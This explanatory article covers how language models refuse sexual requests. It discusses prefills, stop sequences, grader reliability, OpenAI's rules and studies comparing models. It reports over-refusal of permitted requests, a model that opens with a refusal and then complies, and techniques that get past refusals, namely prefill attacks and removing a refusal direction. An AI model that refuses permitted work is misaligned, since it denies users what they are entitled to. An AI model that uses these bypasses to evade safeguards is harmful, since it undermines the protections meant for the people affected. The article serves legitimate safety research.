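# Refusal of sexual content by language models, and how prefills and stop sequences alter it

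## What are refusals, prefills, stop sequences and completion-style prompts?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline certain requests, and the models often decline requests for sexual material. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. Models sometimes over-refuse, which means they refuse requests that the developer's rules allow.

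Whether a model refuses can depend on how it is accessed as well as on what the person asks. Someone typing into a chat window controls only their own messages. A caller, a person or program using the model through a programming interface (an API), may also be able to write the opening of the model's reply, choose a string at which the reply ends, or leave out the chat format. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, no provider can restrict the user's access to these controls.

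### How a model writes a reply

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one, adds it to the reply and runs the model again on the longer text. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the token at step $t$ as

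$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens of the reply before step $t$. The probability of a whole reply of $n$ tokens is the product of these terms:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, so an early word can determine how the rest of a reply goes. After "Unfortunately", for example, most of the likely continuations are bad news. Tokens that somebody typed into $y_{<t}$ enter the formula in the same way as tokens the model generated.

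### From base model to assistant

The first stage of training uses a very large body of text and produces a base model, which can only continue text. It continues a recipe from the first lines, but it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, because both patterns appear on web pages.

Developers then train the base model on conversations. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and maintains software for running them, explains in *Chat templates* that the model still processes a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template formats this sequence, using special tokens to mark who is speaking. Hugging Face compares two models tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, that use completely different markers for the user's turn, and notes that either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. Many templates end the prompt with a marker that opens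 the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The assistant's turn ends when the model produces an end-of-turn token, which it has learned to do once a reply looks complete.

Refusal comes from safety fine-tuning, later training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual ingredients: supervised examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In the supervised part, developers collect pairs of a request and a good reply, where the good reply to a forbidden request is a refusal. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

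$$-\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

on those pairs. The loss is a sum over positions, so each step of training raises the probability of the next token of the refusal, given the request and the part of the refusal already written. The preference methods start from judgements about which of two replies is better. RLHF fits a scoring model to those judgements and trains the language model to produce replies that score well. DPO does without the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one directly.

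Safety tuning greatly reduced harmful output in the models tested by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave base models and their safety-tuned versions 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. The base version of Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of them and the tuned version for none. For Gemma-7B, tuning reduced the rate from 85.4% to 2.1%.

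The refusals also tended to begin the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases, and a tuned Gemma model opened with a single phrase in 96.7%. In a related finding, Qi and colleagues showed that safety fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment.

Fixed wording in the training examples can itself affect how often a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on safety answers that gave only a rationale, then repeated the training with one friendly, neutral phrase in front of every answer. The phrase didn't mention safety or declining. Models trained with it refused harmless requests more often, apparently because they had learned to associate the phrase with refusing.

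### A worked example: forcing a reply into JSON

*Prefill Claude's response*, an early guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the example of extracting a gadget's name, size, price and colour from a paragraph of advertising copy. The output should be in JSON, a text format of labelled fields that other programs can read. If the prompt simply asks for this, the model may well return correct JSON with a friendly sentence before it and an offer of further help after it. Either addition can crash the program that reads the output.

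So the caller writes the beginning of the reply. It sends the request together with an assistant message that contains only the mark that opens a block of JSON code (a "fence" of three backticks with a label). Text that the caller places at the start of the model's own reply, for the model to continue, is a prefill. Normally the chat template would close that message with an end-of-turn token. Hugging Face's software has a setting that removes the token, which leaves the turn open, and the model continues from the last character. If the prefill is $k$ tokens long, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, the first token that the model itself contributes comes from

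$$P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

in the notation of Struppek and colleagues. After the opening of a JSON block, the likely next tokens are JSON. A greeting there would be very odd text.

To keep the closing code fence out of the reply, the caller names it as a stop sequence, a string that makes the serving software end the output when the model writes it. OpenAI accepts up to four stop sequences per request and leaves the matched one out of the text it returns. In its example, a model about to write "Hello world" returns "Hello" if "world" is the stop sequence. The shop receives JSON with no fence at either end.

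A stop sequence is matched without regard to meaning, so it can end a response too early. MemberJunction's *Assistant Prefill & Stop Sequences Guide*, written for developers using the company's software framework, describes what happens when a provider silently ignores the prefill. The model writes a line of introduction and then opens the code block itself. The stop sequence matches the opening fence, so the caller gets the introduction but no data. To prevent this, MemberJunction's software withholds the stop sequence whenever a model does not support the accompanying prefill.

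Developers wanted prefills and stop sequences so that a reply would start and end with the data they needed. Such a reply is shorter and so costs less, because output is billed by the token. The prompt also no longer needs a paragraph asking for JSON and nothing else. MemberJunction also reports far fewer malformed replies, because the format no longer depends on how well the model follows an instruction. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* adds a use closer to creative writing, which is starting the model's turn with a character's name to keep it in character through a long role-play.

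People have also used prefills to avoid unnecessary refusals, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. After such a refusal, a caller could write the first words of a normal answer and let the model continue. A caller could use the same technique against justified refusals. The page also says that Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject prefills.

### What each method changes

Let $\tau(x)$ be the request after the software has wrapped it in the chat template, so that the model computes $P(y_t \mid \tau(x), y_{<t})$. A prefill fixes the first $k$ tokens of $y$ without changing $\tau(x)$. The model therefore receives the same request in the same format, but conditions on an opening that it might never have produced.

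A stop sequence doesn't change any of these probabilities. It only lets the caller limit how much text the model generates and returns, so the tokens before the stopping point are the same ones the model would have produced without it.

The code returned with a reply does not always show whether the model finished it or a stop sequence cut it off. OpenAI's *Create completion* documents an interface that reports both under the same value. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a reply that the model finished, one that a stop sequence ended, one that reached the token limit and one that the company's safety classifiers blocked. The last code is called "refusal", but a model that politely declines in ordinary prose would presumably return the code for a finished reply.

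In completion-style prompting, the caller replaces $\tau(x)$, the request in the chat template, with a text for the model to continue. OpenAI's completion interface accepts plain text without speaker roles, and if the caller sends no text, the model writes as though at the start of a new document. OpenAI's documentation lists only three models for this interface, all old, but anyone running a current open-weight model can prompt it the same way by leaving out the template. Without separate turns, nothing marks where the request ends and the reply begins, so a prefill is just the last part of the prompt.

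Refusals may depend on the prompt format, since safety fine-tuning mostly takes place within it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied models that had become less safe after learning from another model's outputs. The study removed parts of the template in stages, starting with the tokens that mark the start of the text and the end of a turn, then the speaker labels, until only the request remained. The format substantially changed how much safety the models lost, and removing the start and end tokens had a particularly notable effect. No single component explained the whole loss, and the effect of removing the speaker labels varied between models.

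### Attack success rate

Researchers compare methods of getting past refusals by their attack success rate: the share of test requests for which an attack yields content that a grader judges harmful. With $R$ as the set of requests and $S(r)$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r)$$

The definition is simple, but it leaves open how many attempts each request gets and what counts as harmful.

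Struppek and colleagues made up to 115 attempts per request, using 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each. One of their measures counts a request as a success if any attempt worked. Another reports the best single kind of prefill, counting a request as a success if any of that kind's five variants worked. Success rates measured this way rise quickly with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded 2% of the time and attempts were independent, at least one of 115 would succeed for about 90% of requests. Real attempts are not independent, but more attempts still raise the success rate, so the researchers also put each request to the model 115 times without any prefill for comparison.

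Their main test set has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A second set of 313 includes sexual content as one of six categories. So an overall success rate from either set is weak evidence about sexual requests.

Researchers rarely judge harm by reading thousands of replies by hand. The grader is usually either a classifier trained to label replies or a general chat model with a written rubric. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. Struppek and colleagues used two safety models and hid the prefill from both, so that the experimenters' own words could not count against the tested model. A reply had to score at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their headline figures count a success only when both graders agreed.

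*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader matters by comparing four graders with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 replies. Precision is the share of replies flagged by the grader that the annotators also judged harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the grader flagged.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Implied share of replies judged harmful |
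|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | about 45% |
| Trained classifier (HarmBench) | 0.835 | 0.974 | about 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | about 3% |

The last column is calculated from Gao's figures. Depending on the grader, the same replies would give a reported rate of 53% or 3%. Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the grader's precision. This works well for the classifier, lowering 53% to 44%. It makes the chat models' rates less accurate, because these models mainly err by missing harm, so their rates are already too low. These were small models using a rubric that Gao had not tuned, so better graders should be more accurate.

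In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders sort the same 900 replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across graders. The share not labelled a refusal, which also includes evasion and gibberish, ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, a much narrower spread in relative terms. The reference grader put non-refusal at 52.0% and compliance at 16.9%. A paper that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would therefore report about three times the success rate of one that counts only compliance, even with the same replies and the same grader.

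The low compliance figures came mostly from small grader models that misclassified compliant replies as evasive, especially when the replies were fiction. The reference grader classified 26 replies as delivering harmful content inside a fictional frame, and two of the small graders recognised none of them. Bin Safi's requests were for harmful information, not erotica, but much of the sexual material people request is fiction, and a grader that mistakes stories for evasions could miss a lot of it.

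Most human checks suggest that automated graders undercount successes. In a sample of Bin Safi's replies, reweighted to represent the full set, annotators rated 27.1% as compliant, while the reference grader rated 16.5% as compliant. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator judged 494 of 618 replies to be breaches, while the automated grader labelled 402 as breaches. That sample deliberately overrepresented replies on which the grader was uncertain or abstained, so the gap on ordinary replies is probably smaller.

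## Which sexual requests do models refuse, and how consistently?

Sexual requests to language models include health questions, such as those about contraception, and fiction between adults, such as a love scene for a novel or a conversation in which the chatbot plays the user's partner. Other requests seek explicit material about a real person, such as a celebrity or former partner, who never agreed to it. Some requests sexualise minors.

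There is little dispute about how a model should handle most kinds of sexual request. It should answer health questions, because people may need the information, and refuse to produce sexual material about real people or minors, because that harms someone outside the conversation. Fiction and role-play between adults mainly concern the user and the company that runs the model, so whether to allow them is largely a product decision, and companies have made different choices.

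### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. It assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule. OpenAI can vary a system rule through its own messages, for instance for one product or for users of a certain age, but developers (customers who build on the API) and users can't. Developers' instructions outrank those of users. The October 2025 edition treats the four kinds of request as follows.

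| Kind of request | OpenAI's rule | What a developer may change |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual health and education | Answer factually | May limit the product to other subjects |
| Erotica and sexual role-play between adults | Decline, unless the context makes it appropriate (system level) | May forbid more, can't permit more |
| Sexual deepfakes and "revenge porn" of real people | A "hard line" against them, even if OpenAI later permits erotica | Can't permit them |
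| Sexual content involving minors | Never produce it (root level) | Can't permit it |

OpenAI's rule on erotica makes exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, among others. In OpenAI's own example, a model asked for a sexual story about a couple should write a suggestive one and leave out the explicit detail. So a request doesn't qualify as artistic merely because it asks for a story. If it did, the exception would probably cover most erotica, since most erotica is fiction.

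Such a reply refuses part of the request and fulfils the rest, so graders could disagree about whether to count it as a refusal.

The rules are looser for text the user supplies. A model should translate, summarise or proofread sensitive material as long as the model adds nothing new, because the user already has the text. It could proofread a novelist's explicit chapter even though it couldn't write that chapter itself. This exception doesn't cover sexual content involving minors.

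OpenAI reserves the word "prohibited" for that last class, meaning that no context can make it acceptable. Other sexual content is also restricted. Under the same rules, a model declines most erotica, and the company rules out sexual deepfakes of adults.

OpenAI treats refusing a health question about sex as an error. In its example, a user bluntly asks what happens during intercourse. The correct reply explains the biology, and OpenAI lists refusing because the subject is erotic as a violation.

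The hierarchy also applies to prefills. OpenAI notes that developers can send messages in the assistant's role that the model never wrote, and it gives messages in that role no authority. Writing the start of a reply therefore gives a caller no extra permission under the rules, even if it affects what the model generates next.

Businesses have more freedom to tighten the rules than to loosen them. OpenAI encourages developers to keep safety-critical information available to their users but doesn't require it, so a company could confine its chatbot to recipes and have it decline questions about contraception. OpenAI requires developers of products aimed at minors to exclude sexually explicit and suggestive content, and bans those who don't. It also bans users who try to generate or upload child sexual abuse material, and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children,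 the American clearing house for such reports.

A company that writes its own rules still depends on a model to interpret them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested how well models do this, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 written policies averaging about 20 rules each. The model had to list every rule a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 systems tested, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of each other. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies used invented concepts.

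An exact match is a strict standard, since missing one rule out of twenty makes the whole answer wrong. The test also involved judging finished conversations, which can be easier or harder than deciding what to write. But OpenAI's rule on erotica resembles the policies with exceptions, because it bans erotica except in certain contexts. Even a model that has learned the rule well is likely to apply it somewhat inconsistently.

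### The adult mode that OpenAI announced and shelved

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, barred models from producing erotica, but Quartz reported that the company was exploring whether to allow it in age-appropriate contexts. A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had no intention of creating AI-generated pornography. OpenAI later narrowed its definition of "prohibited", a change that Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, places eight months before the company moved to allow erotica in ChatGPT.

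In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT that would let verified adults create erotica. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that Altman insisted the product would not become a porn generator. OpenAI planned to launch it in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. On 10 March 2026 the Hungarian news site Infostart reported another delay, without a new date, in *Nincs új dátum, még tovább kell várni a korhatáros ChatGPT-re*. OpenAI wanted to work first on features it considered more important to users, such as the chatbot's personality, and said the adult mode needed more time.

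Later that month OpenAI put the project on indefinite hold. It said it was shifting towards products for businesses, the same reason it had given for closing its video app Sora. Thubron describes other pressures. Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy, had spoken out against the adult mode, and investors were worried about it after the recent scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has a "Spicy" mode and less strict limits than ChatGPT, and users had flooded the social network X with images in which it had undressed people, including minors. Some regions banned Grok, and xAI had to change it.

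Users struggled to work out what the rules were. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, that ChatGPT had told them it would never allow explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. A model's statement about its own future rules is poor evidence, because it can produce a confident answer about a company decision it has no information about.

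OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the edition of 29 October 2026, which organises the rules around five values, including harm minimisation and respect for people's autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the most serious prohibitions unchanged from the previous edition and the hierarchy of authority fundamentally the same. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists no change to the rule on erotica. OpenAI cautioned that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

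### Stricter rules for teenagers

In December 2025, while its adult mode was delayed, OpenAI added principles for users under 18, the first of which puts their safety ahead of other goals. *OpenAI додає нові правила безпеки для підлітків у ChatGPT*, an article on the Ukrainian site PSM7, reports that with teenagers a model should avoid immersive romantic role-play and not speak as an intimate partner. It should also decline first-person sexual role-play, even when nothing graphic occurs. These rules apply even if the request is presented as fictional, historical or educational. The edition of 18 August 2026 added clarifications about interactions with teenagers, according to Infobae.

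For adults, OpenAI mainly restricts explicit detail, so a model may write a romantic scene but not graphic sex. For teenagers, OpenAI also restricts the form of the conversation, so a model might discuss a love story with a 16-year-old but should not role-play as their romantic partner.

The company planned to apply these rules automatically, using a system that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. An adult whom the system mistook for a teenager would get refusals that the adult rules don't call for, and a teenager it mistook for an adult would get the adult rules. Applying the rules by age is harder through the API, because a model often can't tell whether there is a user separate from the developer, let alone how old that user is.

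### Should models write erotica?

The case for allowing sexual content starts from adults' freedom to decide what they read and write. OpenAI lists user freedom as a general aim, and says that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec appeared. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025), a comparison of four models, cites other researchers who argue that heavy restrictions may treat ordinary sexuality as unhealthy and exclude people who benefit emotionally from AI companions. Lai adds that unpredictable limits hinder romance writers and sex educators.

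Critics worry that users will become emotionally dependent on a system that can't offer real empathy, and that companies will hold records of very private conversations. Minors may also gain access. Infostart suggested that OpenAI was being cautious partly because a system that users could break into would cause a scandal. OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the purposes of its rules.

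These objections support different policies. The concern about dependence applies much more to companionship than to drafting a novel. A company with that concern could allow explicit fiction but forbid the model from playing the user's partner, which is close to the distinction OpenAI makes for teenagers. Privacy is a reason to store less data, and it applies to questions about sexual health as much as to erotica.

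The concern about minors is harder to answer. The risk depends on how often age checks fail and how many teenagers use the product, so a rule that is reasonable for a small service with strict verification might be reckless for a very widely used chatbot. Supporters can reply that refusals by one company don't remove erotica from the internet. Lai, arguing from the other side, similarly observes that users can get around one platform's limits by switching to another. That weakens the case for refusing adults, who can easily go elsewhere, but it is less persuasive for teenagers, many of whom already have ChatGPT and would have to look for something else.

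The Grok scandal is only indirectly relevant to whether companies should offer an adult mode. The images that caused it showed real people, some of them minors, and no serious proposal for an adult mode would allow either. The scandal does give reason to worry about how well a company can enforce those limits. Before permitting explicit text about fictional adults, a company would need good evidence that the same model still refuses sexual requests involving real people or minors.

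### How four models answered the same requests

Lai collected replies in April and May 2025 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Twenty prompts asked for role-play, with five at each of four levels of explicitness: romance, mild physical suggestion, explicit sexual content and graphic description. Another eight asked for sex education, and four were control questions on unrelated subjects such as renewable energy.

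Each role-play reply received a score from 0 to 4. A complete rejection scored 0, and a polite refusal with an alternative scored 1. Romantic play with little physical contact scored 2, sexual undertones scored 3, and direct or strongly implied sexual activity scored 4.

Claude refused all 20 prompts, including a request to plan a romantic date, in much the same words each time. GPT-4o took part in the romantic scenes, but as the requests became more explicit it declined more often and offered to write something romantic instead. Gemini took part at the two least explicit levels, gave mixed responses at the third and refused all five graphic requests. DeepSeek's replies varied even between requests of similar explicitness.

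On one mildly suggestive prompt, Claude scored 0, GPT-4o scored 1, and Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 4. Gemini thus wrote about sexual activity in response to a mild request, although it refused explicit requests for graphic content. The wording of the request may have mattered more to Gemini's response than how sexual the reply would be, though a single prompt can't establish this. Still, the result shows why a model's refusal rate for explicit requests can be a poor guide to how much explicit material it produces.

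DeepSeek began at least three replies by saying that it would keep the conversation respectful, then described intimate physical contact. Lai calls this "performative refusal" and regards it as a facade. Shallow safety alignment might be a simpler explanation, since it could make the opening of a reply cautious without changing the rest. Lai did not investigate the cause, so this is only a guess.

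Mixed replies are also hard to score, because the scale treats refusing and taking part as opposites. Lai's description of DeepSeek is inconsistent in places. Lai presents one reply as an example of explicit participation even though it has a score of 1, and presents another as both a flat refusal and a mixed reply. The passages Lai prints show that mixed replies occur, but their frequency is much less certain.

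The sample is small, as Lai acknowledges. Suppose a model has a fixed probability $p$ of going along with a request of a certain kind. The chance that it refuses $n$ independent requests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit for $p$ when a test has found no failures:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Claude's 20 refusals are compatible with a compliance rate of up to about 14%, and Gemini's five refusals of graphic requests with a rate of up to about 45%. These limits assume a random sample of what people ask, but the prompts were all in English, and several of the published examples use the same scenario, in which the model plays the user's girlfriend. The results are weak evidence about third-person fiction, where a model might behave differently.

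Companies have since replaced all four models, so the study is better evidence that products can respond very differently to the same request than it is of how any current model responds.

Lai's study also can't show whether Claude's refusals were mistakes. Refusing to plan a fictional date looks excessive, but it was an over-refusal only if Anthropic's rules allowed the request. Lai deliberately examined only the replies and made no assumptions about what each company intended.

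### Health questions

A mistaken refusal probably does the most harm when someone asks about sexual health, but there is little evidence on how models handle these questions. Lai included eight educational prompts, but the findings in the article concern the role-play prompts. OpenAI lists refusing a basic question about intercourse as a violation, which suggests that the company had this error in mind, but the example doesn't show how often it happens.

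Lai cites a study of SnehAI, a chatbot for young people in India, in which nearly half of users' messages were deeply personal questions about sexual and reproductive health. SnehAI exists to answer such questions, so the proportion would be much lower on a general chatbot, but the study shows that young people will ask a chatbot these questions when it is designed for them. Requests for erotica contain the same words, so a model that refused messages because they contained sexual words, whatever their purpose, would fail these users.

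To measure how consistently models refuse sexual requests, researchers would need pairs of requests that share vocabulary but differ in purpose, such as a medical question and a request for an explicit scene. They would need both kinds because a model that refused everything would look perfectly consistent on a test made up only of erotica. The refusal rate on the medical requests would measure over-refusal, and comparing it with the rate on the explicit requests would show whether the model distinguishes between them.

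### Sexual content compared with violence

A model can also apply different standards to different subjects. In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, Balestri (2024) compared sexual phrases with phrases about violence and drugs, submitting each one 30 times in a fresh session. The model gave a relevant answer to about 37% of the sexual requests on average and about 68% of the others. Balestri worded the requests to make refusals less likely, so an ordinary user would probably have met more refusals in both groups.

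The gap was large and, by a statistical test, very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test is less convincing than it looks, because each group contained fewer than ten phrases. Repeating a phrase 30 times shows how the model treats that phrase, not how it treats sexual content in general. The averages also depend heavily on which phrases were included, since the rates for individual sexual phrases ranged from 0% to 90%.

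Balestri also found that the model was stricter when a phrase mentioned a woman. In one pair of otherwise identical phrases, it answered the one about a man 26 times out of 30 and the one about a woman twice out of 30. Balestri suggests that companies had reacted to bad publicity, which often concerned sexual images of women. But the model also answered 80% of requests about killing a man and none about killing a woman, so the difference may reflect a general caution about harm to women and have little to do with sexual content.

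OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4o, so these numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Balestri's design still has one advantage over Lai's because it repeated every request, showing that the same words could succeed in one session and fail in the next. The shortest explicit phrase got an answer in 16 of 30 attempts, so anyone who tried it once could have concluded either that the model allowed it or that it didn't.

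### Finding out what a model refuses

Lai and Balestri both chose their topics in advance, so they could find only the refusals they thought to look for. Most companies don't publish the examples they use to train their models to refuse. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used prefilling to try to reconstruct the list of refused topics without those examples.

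Their method works much as a search engine explores the web, following each page's links to new pages. It begins with a general phrase about sensitive subjects. A prefill makes the model continue with a list of terms, and the researchers keep up to ten from each list. Software removes terms that mean nearly the same as earlier ones. The model then writes six requests for help with each new term, and the researchers send these back to it as though from a user. If the model refuses at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them, the term counts as refused and becomes a starting point for further lists. At the end, a language model groups similar terms into topics.

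The prefill only produces candidates for the list of refused subjects. Each candidate is then tested without the prefill, because a model completing a prefilled sentence may name subjects it would normally discuss. Those it refuses in this test stay on the list.

Rager and colleagues checked their method on Tulu-3-8B, whose forbidden topics were already known because its developers had published its safety training data. The data covered 36 topics. In their abstract, they report that the method recovered 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but their detailed results add up to 30, which matches the recall of 0.83 that they give elsewhere.

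Asking the model to list the topics it would not discuss recovered 28 of them, with fewer prompts than prefilling. Prefilling added two topics on this model, one about subjective questions and the other about kinds of output the model can't produce. Both approaches found every topic in the categories of harmful language, misinformation and privacy. They did worse on conversational requests that treat the model as a person, such as sharing a dream with it.

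The advantage was clearer on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. The new method revealed refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had not. The researchers also examined a model that Perplexity had retrained to remove this censorship. The retraining worked well in the full version, but similar refusals reappeared when the researchers stored the model's parameters at lower precision, a common way to run a large model on cheaper hardware. Refusal behaviour can therefore differ between two copies of what users would regard as the same model.

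DeepSeek-R1 also tended to stop reasoning immediately before it refused. In a balanced set of 300 replies, this happened in 96% of the refusals. However, only 60% of the replies with cut-off reasoning were refusals, so the cut-off did not reliably predict one. It also seemed to cause few refusals. When the researchers forced the reasoning to stop on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, including one about types of tea.

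Rager and colleagues found that the models they compared treated subjects such as human trafficking and harassment similarly but differed on drug use and cheating at school. Lai's results suggest a similar pattern for sexual content, with models broadly resisting the most graphic requests but differing widely on milder ones.

A list of topics only partly shows which sexual requests a model refuses. In an early version of the method, the researchers put each term into a simple fixed question and missed refusals that depended on how a user phrased the request. They found more refusals after having the model write realistic requests first. The problem would be severe for sexual content, since "sex" as a topic includes contraception, love scenes and abuse. If a model answered four health questions and refused two requests for erotica, the method would record the topic as allowed. If the model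 answered two health questions and refused four requests for erotica, the method would record the topic as forbidden, and the result would not show the health answers.

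## What triggers a refusal inside the model?

Before a language model starts its reply, each of its layers represents every token it has read as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Requests with something in common tend to have similar activations, so researchers can look for a pattern that accompanies refusals, alter it and see whether the model still refuses. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes mainly from open-weight models.

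### Finding a refusal direction

A list of $d$ numbers marks a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. With $H$ as a set of harmful requests, $B$ as a set of harmless ones and $a(x)$ as the activation once the model has read request $x$, they computed

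$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x)$$

Averaging over the 128 requests in each group cancels most of what is specific to individual requests, such as topic or length, and subtracting one average from the other leaves what differs between the groups. Because a model has many layers, this calculation gives many candidates for $r$. The researchers kept the one that affected refusals most in a separate test while changing other behaviour least.

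A difference between two averages doesn't prove that a model uses it, so the researchers changed the activations of 13 open-weight chat models while the models were running. They either added the direction to the activations or removed the part of each activation that lay along it. The models came from five families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Without these changes, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and answered most of 100 harmless ones. Removing the direction largely stopped the refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

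The models refused the harmful requests but not the others, so a direction found this way could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction's meaning is unclear and that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Their harmful requests came from general benchmarks, so the experiment is only weak evidence about erotica.

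### The same direction in other languages

A refusal direction found in English also affects refusal in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Korean and Yoruba. Removing the English direction substantially increased compliance with harmful requests in all 13. The researchers then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests in three models. Removing these directions raised compliance to about 90% or more in nearly every language. Adding a direction reduced compliance to almost nothing in most languages.

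Before anyone intervened, the models were still much less safe in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has the same refusal direction in each language but is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones outside English. To support this, they measured how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of request separated, with a maximum score of 1. Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. However, the score predicts compliance poorly. Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, but it complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba requests and only 3.5% of the German ones.

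If this account is right, a refusal requires at least two steps. The model recognises what kind of request it has received, and that recognition leads it to decline. Wang and colleagues cite other research in which models represented harmfulness and refusal separately. Their own study can't show whether models apply different standards of taste in different languages, because it used translations of the same harmful requests in every language.

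### One direction or several?

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some sets concerned crime or hate speech, while others contained incomplete questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities. The set closest to a matter of taste covered "potentially inappropriate topics".

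The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions computed from different samples of the same kind of request usually scored above 0.95, while directions for different kinds typically scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for safety refusals and content-policy refusals were more similar to each other than to those for admissions of inability.

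Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the direction's strength increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. On Gemma-2-9B, adding the direction for inappropriate topics made the model refuse all 200 test requests, including 100 that were harmless and unrelated to that category.

The results of removing a direction are harder to interpret because the figures don't fit together well. Joad and colleagues report that removing a general safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% on the other kinds of request, such as incomplete questions. However, in their table for a mixed pool of requests, removing the same direction overturned only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of request overturned 70% to 87%. Both sets of figures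 suggest that refusals share a component that no single category captures completely.

The researchers also found support for this using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into many simpler features. A small core of features was common to many kinds of refusal. Others, such as legal disclaimers in refusals to give professional advice, appeared with only one or a few kinds. All three models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may be organised differently. Base models sometimes refuse too, and Joad and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism.

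The choice of direction affects the reason a model gives for refusing more than whether it refuses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. Adding the direction for either kind of refusal generally raised the refusal rate, most in Llama models and least in Gemma, but the models gave different reasons depending on which direction was added.

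The reason a model gives for refusing may have little to do with the request. In one of Joad and colleagues' examples, the user asked either how to rob an old lady or why the model had hit them. With a refusal direction added, the model said it was not supposed to be sexually suggestive. So a user who is told that a request was too sexual can't be sure that sexual content caused the refusal.

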